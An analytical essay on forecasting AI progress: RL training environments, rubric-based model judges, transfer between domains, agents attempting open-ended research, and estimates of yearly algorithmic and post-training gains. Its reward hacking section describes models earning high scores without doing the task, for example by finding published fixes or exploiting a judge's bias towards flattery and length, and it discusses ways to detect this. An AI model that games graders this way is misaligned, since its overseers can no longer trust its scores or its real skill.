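Models' abilities vary across types of task even more than their rates of improvement do. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that the horizons were similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive screens poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. Models could still be improving just as fast at visual computer use from a lower starting point.

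### The supply of good training tasks

RL compute is of little use without suitable tasks. Most interviewees who discussed prices with Barber and Denain said a task costs $200 to $2,000, though a complicated software task occasionally costs $20,000. A faithful copy of a product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, about 15 times as much as a simple replica of a website. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as shared use.

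These sums are still small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research and development compute was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of compute to train on each task. Buying cheap tasks can therefore cost more than it saves. If a developer buys 10,000 tasks at $200 each, for $2 million, and a fifth of them are faulty, training on the faulty ones wastes $4.8 million of compute.

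Interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. Experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard, and some contractors may quietly use language models to write the tasks. One researcher complained that many companies sell website copies that are too buggy to use for training.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2 or 3 per cent of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. At a success rate of 2 per cent, 64 attempts have a 73 per cent chance of including at least one success. One interviewee would discard a task once the pass rate reached about 70 per cent. Developers therefore need to keep adding harder tasks as models improve.

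Coding tasks are unusually easy to create and grade automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe a method in which a language model inserts bugs into working software and keeps each one that makes an existing test fail. That test then grades the attempted fixes, so thousands of tasks need little human labour. In medicine, law and finance, companies hire professionals to write the tasks, the expected solutions and the scoring rules.

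Even so, developers are expanding into those areas. Barber and Denain heard that demand was growing fast for training tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. They also heard that maths might be shrinking as a share of training, partly because skills from maths tasks transfer less well.

### When a model earns the score without doing the task

Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the task's author wanted. A model asked to repair a program might search online for the published fix, or look through the repository for a later version that already contains it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

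Suppose a model solves a task as intended on 2 per cent of attempts and exploits a loophole on another 4 per cent. The grader gives both the same score, so two-thirds of the attempts that RL reinforces exploit the loophole. The training score may then rise towards 100 per cent while the model gets worse at the real task.

More compute can make this worse. If a model stumbles on a loophole once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 1,000 attempts has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, while a run of 100,000 almost certainly will. Graders that worked in small experiments can therefore fail in large ones. Environment builders say graders take many rounds of checking to get right.

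### Would better environments bring a sudden jump?

Some people concluded from these problems that RL had not yet been properly tested, because companies had scaled up the compute but trained on poor environments. They expected capabilities to improve sharply once good environments arrived.

Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that companies had been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and that this work probably already accounted for much of the progress in those years. If so, further improvements would be needed just to keep the trend going. A steady trend can be the sum of many advances that each look dramatic to the people working on them. Greenblatt counted perhaps two breakthroughs in 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at large scale and generative pretraining.

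One objection is that companies had only recently begun to take environment quality seriously. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would be diverted from other projects nearly as valuable, so the overall pace would change little. Environments would produce a jump only if they were a much better use of money than everything else, and there was little public evidence of that.

A lack of money would not prevent gradual improvement. Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion would buy 1 million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Anthropic and OpenAI could afford that, but finding and managing the workers would take time.

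A second objection is that models will soon build environments for themselves, which could make progress self-reinforcing. Greenblatt expected models to help people build mediocre environments well before models could build good ones alone, so the effect should be gradual. The coding methods that Kourabi and Patel describe fit this expectation, since language models already install the software and insert the bugs, while ordinary tests check the results.

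Companies might also be making mistakes in their largest training runs that they will soon fix. But Greenblatt thought fixing them was unlikely to be worth more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, or about half a year of progress.

Greenblatt already had some evidence for this view. In an earlier essay, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged that progress on software tasks that year was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up RL. Later evidence mostly fits too. METR's time horizons were still growing exponentially in November 2026, and the biggest jump of that year, Claude Mythos, seems to have come more from pretraining than from better environments. However, Epoch AI found a one-off jump when reasoning models first appeared, so a new training method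 can evidently cause one, even if better tasks for an existing method usually don't.

### Rubrics and model judges

When a task has no single correct answer, developers can have a language model grade the responses. They often give this grader a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. In one scoring method, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a response earns the weight of every good feature it has and every bad feature it avoids, and the total is divided by the sum of all the weights.

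Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 3 points for naming the likely cause, 2 for explaining when to seek emergency care, and 1 for not inventing statistics. A response that names the cause and invents no statistics, but leaves out the emergency advice, scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the judge mistakes a vague warning for the emergency advice, the score rises to 1, and RL reinforces vague warnings.

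*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Judges may give higher scores to long answers, flattery, or responses that claim to be correct. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls.

True quality can't be observed directly, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family as a proxy. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and the stronger judge both grade the model's responses to unfamiliar prompts. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, that is a sign of hacking. A training judge that was always too generous by the same amount wouldn't produce this pattern, because all its scores would be raised equally. The stronger judge can also be wrong,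 and this comparison would miss any flaw that both judges share.

A small run in *Autorubric* (2026) shows that the method can produce gains cheaply. The run used about 320 prompts, with roughly seven criteria each, and the judging cost about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. On 81 separate prompts, the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 while responses became a third shorter, so longer answers don't explain the gain. But the test was small, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive.

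Rubrics can also supplement automatic checking. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes work that combined exact scores for closed problems with rubric scores for open questions and got better results than using either alone.

### Does training in one area help in others?

If RL on mathematics taught models to think more carefully in every subject, developers would not need a grader for each one. Some skills carry over. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), RL on mathematics preserved or slightly improved the scores of two small models on general reasoning and programming tests. But those tests also have checkable answers, so the results are weak evidence about open-ended work.

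*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests this more directly by varying the training prompts and the source of the reward separately, in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Neither choice made much difference to results in mathematics and programming. RL on ordinary chat prompts, scored by a reward model, improved maths results nearly as much as RL on maths problems with checked answers. On open-ended questions, gains required a reward model and grew as the training prompts became more open-ended. With automatic checking, performance plateaued whatever the prompts were.

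The large improvement in mathematics from chat training is surprising. The most likely explanation is that RL mainly brought out abilities the base models already had, which many kinds of reward can do. That may not hold for long RL runs in which leading developers try to go well beyond those early gains. The experiments also covered only single responses of limited length, without extended reasoning.

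There is less evidence about agents. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most open research on RL with verifiable rewards trains in a single domain, usually code or maths, and reports gains there. Leading developers train on many domains at once, which should help, but outsiders then can't easily tell whether a skill transferred or was trained directly.

GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work, contains more than 1,000 tasks, such as preparing tax returns and slides, from 44 occupations. Experts compare the model's work with a human professional's. According to Kourabi and Patel, GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71 per cent of comparisons. Post-trained models can therefore do valuable work that no simple program could grade. But companies also run RL on spreadsheets and presentations, so the result is not evidence that the skills came from training on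 mathematics or code.

### Open-ended research

In the hardest recent test, agents had to do original AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agent's results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

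The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions similar to the human researchers', but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have favoured their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. Still, Kirgis and colleagues observed that AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, and that the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This bears on training because the agents had a useful signal but were poor at acting on it.

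Using such feedback for RL would be expensive. At the same budget per attempt, 64 attempts at one research question would cost up to $192,000 and take six days before the model's first update. Long projects are therefore hard to train on even with a good judge.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite these rejections and see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The rejections show a gap, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing.

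*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, provides some evidence of improvement over time on a task scored by people. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them. The staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) adds that METR had few judgement tasks, which makes the rate of improvement hard to predict.

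Performance on open-ended tasks can therefore improve and still fall further behind performance on checkable tasks. The most direct evidence for this is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared benchmark forecasts with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, so the extrapolations were about nine and six hours. The gap between the extrapolated and internal figures had roughly tripled since June.

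These ratios depend on estimated benchmark scores and on which tasks employees choose to delegate, and those tasks may get harder as models improve. Much of the work was also programming or running experiments, so the contrast is more between tidy tasks with a clear goal and ordinary work than between code and other subjects. In ordinary work, the goal may be vague and the necessary information scattered.

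### Applying a maths or coding multiplier to general capability

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is specific to the benchmark used to measure it. Suppose, for illustration, that post-training has a CEG of 10 on checkable tasks and 2 on open-ended ones. Because these gains are multipliers, it makes sense to average their logarithms. The overall gain is then about 4.5 with equal weights, or about 2.8 if open-ended work gets 80 per cent of the weight. Nobody has a reliable CEG for open-ended tasks, so any overall figure is partly a guess.

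An average can also mislead when a job needs both engineering and judgement. In the research test, the agents' strong engineering did not make up for their poor judgement, and both papers failed. But the same agents can save a lot of time if people make the judgements and leave the engineering to them. So a multiplier measured on code is a better guide to how much faster a skilled programmer might work than to when a model could run a project alone.

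Greenblatt expected the larger or better pretraining behind the 2026 models to be most noticeable on tasks where RL helps less. If that is right, judging by tests of mathematics and code overstates post-training's share of progress in open-ended work and understates the share from lower pretraining loss.

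## How do forecasters estimate the yearly gain from post-training?

No one has directly measured how much post-training adds to capability each year, so forecasters estimate the yearly factor for all software progress and divide it by the factor for pretraining loss alone, which is about 3. Guesses at the total include 4.5, 6.3 and 10, which leave a factor of 1.5 to 3.3 a year for all the gains that don't show up in pretraining loss, of which post-training is only a part.

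### The loss-based rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles or news text. To find out how much less compute newer models needed for the same loss, the researchers took the Chinchilla formula and made each parameter and each token count for more every year:

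N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and training tokens, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates g and h describe how quickly better methods increase the effective number of parameters and tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 21 months and effective data every 14, effective compute would double every 8.4 months, because 1/21 + 1/14 = 1/8.4.

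The median estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to a yearly factor of 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. Forecasters usually round the factor to 3. According to Epoch AI, updated data later widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

Ho and Besiroglu's team deliberately left out post-training, and a measure based on loss would have missed most of its effect anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study.

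*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines the loss-based rate with several others, including one based on prices. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond with open models fell by about 3.2 times a year. This is close to the loss-based rate of 3 but only weakly supports it, because the price reflects the cost of running a model, whereas the loss-based rate concerns the cost of training one. Distilling large models into small ones can cut running costs quickly even if training methods barely improve.

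### Three guesses at the total

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised the estimated rate from 3 to about 4.5 in May 2025. Greenblatt got this number "by eyeballing" the improvement from extra compute and comparing it with the progress that seemed to come from better methods. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since methods had improved much faster in areas such as competition programming. Greenblatt was also sympathetic to substantially higher estimates.

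Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked on the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimated a yearly factor of 6.3 in the same month, based on several comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, beat the original GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies a yearly factor of at least 2.8. Comparisons between successive models in Alibaba's Qwen family suggested yearly factors of 3 to 10 on science and general knowledge, and more than 10 on mathematics and code.

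The Qwen figures came from models released seven months apart, so converting them to yearly rates magnifies any error. A threefold saving in seven months becomes 6.6-fold over a year, and a fourfold saving becomes almost 11-fold.

Lifland also guessed that the improvement in Qwen models at a fixed amount of compute was worth about 4 times more compute a year. Lifland's overall estimate from the evidence was also about 4 times a year, with most weight given to general ability and only a little to mathematics and code.

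Finally, Lifland allowed for improvements that save more compute in larger training runs, guessing that these might speed up progress by a third. Because yearly factors multiply, the increase applies to the logarithm, so the rate rises from 4 to 4^(4/3), or about 6.3. Lifland was very unsure about the size of this allowance. Without it, the total is only a little below Greenblatt's.

In early 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The estimate is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. Ho based it on individual comparisons and a review of published estimates, whose error bars ran from about 1.1 to 300. In one comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did substantially better on MMLU. Ho converted that improvement into a factor of 2 to 5 a year, well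 below the overall guess.

| Forecaster | Total software progress a year | Remainder a year, if loss-based progress is 3 | Remainder over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Lifland | 6.3 | 2.1 | 9 |
| Ho | 10 | 3.3 | 37 |

The three guesses are not independent. All three forecasters used the 2024 study as a reference point, and Lifland also built on Greenblatt's analysis and consulted Ho. Ho's informal guess at the time also worked out to about 4.5, so his estimate more than doubled in less than a year.

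The remainder is even less certain than the totals. Dividing Ho's interval by 3 gives a range of 0.7 to 17, and a value below 1 would mean that capability had improved more slowly than expected from the loss. The divisor is also uncertain. If loss-based progress were 6.4 a year, the fast end of its original interval, it would account for all of Lifland's total.

### What else is in the remainder?

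Better training data probably makes up a large share of the remainder. Adding well-explained maths solutions to the pretraining data may greatly improve a model's maths while barely changing its loss on Wikipedia. Dividing the total by 3 then assigns that improvement to the remainder, even though it came from pretraining. Scaffolding, longer context and longer reasoning can also add capability that the loss doesn't show.

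Ho suspects that better data accounts for most software progress, mainly because a factor of 10 a year seems too large for algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a nearly million-fold reduction in the compute needed between two models whose designs have a lot in common. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

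Some of the benefit of better data is already in the loss-based rate of 3, because Ho and colleagues couldn't tell whether newer models needed fewer tokens because the text was better or because the algorithms learned more from it. Data that improves predictions of Wikipedia therefore counts towards that rate, and data that helps only with tasks counts towards the remainder.

Greenblatt would not count some improvements in data as software progress. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for training may be a few lines of code, and it can be reused in every later run. RL environments that thousands of contractors build by hand are more like equipment, because a company accumulates them by spending money. If models generate the environments instead, Greenblatt would count the compute they use as training compute. A forecaster who follows these rules will estimate a lower rate of software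 progress than one who counts every improvement in data.

The loss-based rate may also have changed since its data ended in 2023. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that it had fallen somewhat below 3, partly because companies had shifted their focus from loss to task performance. If it had fallen to 2, dividing Greenblatt's total of 4.5 by it would leave 2.25 instead of 1.5. Post-training would then seem more important, but partly because companies had moved researchers to it who would otherwise have improved pretraining.

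### Estimates for post-training alone

In principle, forecasters could add up the gains from individual techniques instead of doing the subtraction. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a draft for the AI risk organisation SaferAI. They started from compute-equivalent gains like those in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, lowered them to reflect an "average task", and estimated how well the techniques would work together.

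The researchers applied the first adjustment to WebGPT, which taught a model to use a web browser. They estimated its CEG at about 20 for answering questions but lower for other work, and used 8 overall. Including a second search technique brought the combined gain from tools to 9. Toolformer had a CEG of about 7 but overlapped with the earlier tools, so they raised its gain to the power of 0.3 before multiplying, which gave 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.

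They then combined five groups of techniques, with the largest gain first and a smaller exponent for each group after it:

Total = C₁ × C₂^0.6 × C₃^0.36 × C₄^0.216 × C₅^0.13

By October 2023, the five groups had gains of about 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula gives a total of roughly 45,000, whereas multiplying the five gains would give about 860 million. The total had grown about tenfold a year since 2020.

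This rate depends mainly on the constant 0.6, which the researchers chose by judgement. A constant of 0.3 gives growth of about 4 times a year, and 0.8 gives about 40 times. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold rate too seriously, partly because newer techniques often used more compute. The rate is also a poor estimate of what RL adds today, because it includes gains from prompting and scaffolding, which require no training, and covers a period that ends a year before the first reasoning models.

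Epoch AI reports a lower estimate from Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing dangerous capabilities) puts post-training progress at 3 times a year. Anthropic called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning. Multiplying it by the loss-based rate gives a total of 9, close to Ho's 10, but Ho did not calculate 10 this way and doubted that Anthropic meant its number to be taken seriously. The SaferAI draft's tenfold rate for post-training would give a total of 30.

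### Finding the least compute for each score

Forecasters can estimate the total more directly from scores on broad sets of benchmarks. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

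Scher chose a series of scores and, for each one, found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one. A line through those models shows how quickly the compute requirement fell. If the first model to reach a score used 10^25 operations, and a year later another reached it with 5 × 10^23, the yearly factor is 20.

The lines ranged from about 2 a year at one score to 30,000 at another. Scher gave more weight to the better-supported lines and got an average of 57, rounded to 60 in the title. The median was 16. After considering other evidence, Scher made an overall guess of 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

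Inefficient early models can distort such lines. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. OpenAI didn't achieve that reduction in a month, and may have had more efficient methods than xAI all along. Treating it as one month's progress would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, over a year. When a critic raised this problem, Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16.

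The larger problem for forecasts of leading models is that this method measures how quickly others catch up. The first developer to reach a score has to discover how to do it, while later ones already know it's achievable and can train on a stronger model's output. A catch-up rate of 20 helps estimate how soon many companies will be able to build today's best model, but it doesn't mean the leading company's methods improve 20-fold each year.

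### Regressing capability on compute and date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical method that the Epoch Capabilities Index also uses to put models on a single scale. They fitted results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family use nearly the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models not distilled from larger ones. The yearly factor for software progress is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

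Most of the uncertainty comes from k. If extra compute adds less capability, better methods must account for more of the progress. The first two Llama families gave yearly factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the full range was 1 to 50.

Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough check on the slope. On this scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pretraining compute, scores 2.09. That implies a k of about 0.14, which is lower than the Llama average. Some of GPT-4.5's gain probably came from better methods, so the true slope may be even lower and software progress faster, although more RL might have raised GPT-4.5's score.

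A second version estimates both effects at once. Brendan Halstead, one of the developers of a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model, fitted an equation of this form to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

ECI = c + u × log₁₀ F + v × t

Here t is the release date in years, c is a constant, u is the number of points from ten times more compute, and v is the number of points from a year of better methods at fixed compute. A year of better methods adds as many points as v/u orders of magnitude more compute, so the yearly factor is 10^(v/u). For example, if ten times more compute adds 10 points and a year of better methods adds 13, the factor is 10^1.3, or about 20.

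| Models that Halstead included | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| All models | About 20 |
| Models not known to be distilled | About 20 |
| Models that set a record for compute efficiency | About 30 |
| Record-setting models not known to be distilled | About 8 |

The spread from 8 to 30 corresponds to a ratio v/u between 0.9 and 1.5. Because the ratio is an exponent, small changes in the slopes have a large effect. The slopes are also hard to separate, since newer models usually have both more compute and better methods.

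Progress may have sped up during the period that these studies average over. The *Rosetta Stone* analysis found that leading models gained 0.352 points a year until about April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. If compute grew by a factor of 4.5 each year throughout and k was 0.168, compute contributed about 0.25 points a year. The remaining gain implies a yearly software factor of 1.8 before April 2024 and 13 after it.

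That is much faster progress than we would expect from pretraining loss. It is consistent with the rise of RL, but the fitted break came several months before OpenAI released o1. The method also falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time in tests on artificial data that contained none. Some of the later gain came from models writing longer answers, which raises scores without adding to training compute.

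### Problems with the compute and the scores

Both methods require the total training compute for each model, but companies rarely publish the RL part. Most estimates therefore count only pretraining compute, even though the benchmark scores include the benefits of RL. For example, a score might have taken 10^25 operations last year, all of it pretraining, and 10^24 operations of pretraining plus 10^24 of RL this year. Counting only pretraining would show a tenfold reduction in compute, when the real reduction is fivefold.

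Ignoring RL compute probably caused only a small error for most models up to 2025. Scher thought post-training usually took less than 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining, with Grok 4 a clear exception. The error will grow as companies spend more on RL, making software progress look faster than it is.

Distillation also hides compute. Ho and Denain's team excluded distilled models from their main estimate, but including them lowered the yearly factor only from 6 to 5. Companies often don't say whether they used distillation, so separating distilled models from the rest is unreliable. Scher argued that estimates of catch-up rates should include distilled models, since developers who are catching up will normally learn from existing models if they can.

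Developers also train for the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks. Anson Ho thought this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because models carry some of their skills over to other tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the scores attainable at fixed compute rose over time mainly in mathematics, which implies a yearly factor close to 1 on most of their other benchmarks. A single rate for all abilities can therefore be badly wrong for a particular ability.

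### When better laboratories use more compute

Regressions can also mistake differences between companies for the effect of compute. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises this objection to the loss-based study, which assumes that models from the same year have equally good methods. But some companies have better algorithms and data than others, which may affect how much compute they choose to use.

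Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a score. Laboratory B uses ten times as much compute as laboratory A, and its better methods add another 5 points. A researcher who assumes the two laboratories' methods are equally good will credit the whole 15-point gap to compute.

Suppose that over the next year both laboratories increase their compute tenfold and improve their methods by 10 points, so that each gains 20. The true yearly factor for software progress is 10. The researcher attributes 15 of the 20 points to compute and 5 to better methods, and gets 10^(5/15), or about 2.2. If the laboratory with less compute has the better methods instead, the initial gap between the laboratories is only 5 points. The researcher then attributes 15 points to better methods and gets 10^(15/5), or 1,000.

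The bias can therefore be upward or downward. Ho, whose paper Whitfill criticised, called the objection potentially devastating and accepted that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The *Rosetta Stone* analysis largely avoids the problem by estimating k within a family of models from one company. But only three Llama families had enough data, and the best slope for Llama may be wrong for other companies' models.

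### Gains that depend on scale

Forecasters who use a single yearly factor also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argue that this is false for most of the measured progress in pretraining. They reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023. Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction to the balance of parameters and data accounted for a factor of 3.7. Both changes save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs.

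Everything else in the reconstruction contributed a factor of about 2.6, or 17 per cent a year. Much of the progress that looked like a steady flow of inventions may therefore have come from using two old ones at larger scales. If developers had kept the same Transformer and simply increased compute, measured progress would have been rapid relative to an LSTM but zero relative to the first Transformer.

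Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses larger figures from an earlier version of the MIT study to estimate what would have happened without growth in compute. The gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold (about 3.5-fold a year) with the actual growth, but would have been only 155-fold (about 1.9-fold a year) with compute held at 10^18 operations. Most of that smaller gain still comes from the Transformer.

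These numbers rely on extrapolating results from models with fewer than 30 million parameters by about five orders of magnitude. Forethought also cites studies in which mixture-of-experts designs save more compute in larger runs, whereas the MIT team treated them as equally useful at every scale. If those studies are right, even more of the progress depended on scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares forecasters' usual calculation to the way economists measure productivity. Economists attribute growth in output that extra labour and capital can't explain to technological progress. Forecasters similarly attribute growth in capability that extra compute can't explain to better methods, but this is misleading if new methods work only when there is enough compute to use them.

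This helps explain why people can use the same evidence to adjust the rate in opposite directions. Lifland was forecasting leading models whose compute was still growing, so gains that increase with scale were a reason to raise the rate from 4 to 6.3. Someone forecasting progress with a fixed supply of chips should lower the rate.

It isn't clear how much this applies to post-training. Forethought thinks the gains from RL probably grow with scale, as they did with pretraining in the chess experiments. But no one has measured how the CEG of RL changes with compute in large language models, so forecasters can't yet apply the same correction to the remainder.

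### Is RL an efficiency gain at all?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that forecasters combine several kinds of improvement that shouldn't share one exponential rate. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better core learning algorithms have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, which is an efficiency gain of at most about 30 per cent a year. More efficient code can help a lot, but only until the chip is running at its maximum rate.

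Byrnes also doubts a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that better methods cut the compute needed about fourfold each year. Some of this gain may be double counted. If expanding a cluster lowers its chips from 60 to 40 per cent of their maximum speed, and engineers then get them back to 60 per cent, the company might record a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But the chips are only as efficient as they were before the expansion, and the company's compute figures already include the added chips.

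As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on basic reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (roughly 6-fold), better data (8-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and more efficient code (2.5-fold). Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The split is a guess, but it suggests that software progress has been much slower than 10-fold a year for small models on tests that don't need reasoning training.

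RL is in none of these categories because Byrnes doesn't count it as an efficiency gain. On this view, the remainders of 1.5 to 3.3 aren't compute savings. One reader replied that RL does save compute, because it lets a small model match a much larger base model.

For the newest models, estimating that saving requires a long extrapolation. GPT-5 scores 0.88 points above GPT-4o on the *Rosetta Stone* scale. Using the average slope from the Llama models, matching that gain by adding compute alone would take about 190 times as much. The estimate is about 80 times with the steepest of the three slopes and about 1,500 times with the shallowest. Nobody has trained a model with that much compute using GPT-4o's methods, and its score might level off before it reached GPT-5's.

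Forecasters can avoid this conversion by predicting performance directly. Lifland and colleagues recommended this in the SaferAI draft after finding that CEGs become harder to interpret over longer periods. But a trend in performance doesn't show what would happen if compute growth slowed, so forecasters still need an estimate of software progress to predict that.

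## How much does the estimate change projections of AI progress?

While compute keeps growing quickly, assuming that software progress is 10x a year instead of 3x changes a forecast less than you might expect from the gap between those rates. The choice matters much more if compute growth slows.

### A worked projection

Suppose a milestone needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's leading models have. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and software progress is a factor s, then

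years needed = 6 / (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ s)

If g is 4.5 and s is 3, effective compute grows by 1.13 orders of magnitude a year (0.65 + 0.48), and the milestone is 5.3 years away. The table also uses the guesses of Greenblatt (4.5), Lifland (6.3) and Ho (10).

| Software progress a year | Years needed if compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Years needed if compute grows 1.55-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
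| 4.5 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| 6.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Raising the estimate from 3 to 10 brings the milestone forward by 1.7 years if compute keeps growing fast, and by 4 years if that growth slows. When compute grows slowly, most of the progress has to come from better methods, so how fast they improve matters more.

The slower case is plausible for the 2030s. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimated that the compute of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies were spending more. At that pace, a single system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Once spending stops rising, compute will grow only because computation gets cheaper, at a rate Nesov estimated at 1.4-fold a year. One commenter, who expected chip production to keep expanding, estimated 1.56-fold.

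In the table, software progress continues at the same rate when growth in compute slows. That assumption is optimistic, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Another commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

The link between compute and research is central to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which predicts METR's time horizon. To calculate the horizon, METR times skilled people on over a hundred software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

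The forecast rests on two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and E is the compute spent on experiments. Better methods multiply training compute by a factor A, so effective compute is A × C. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much running more experiments helps.

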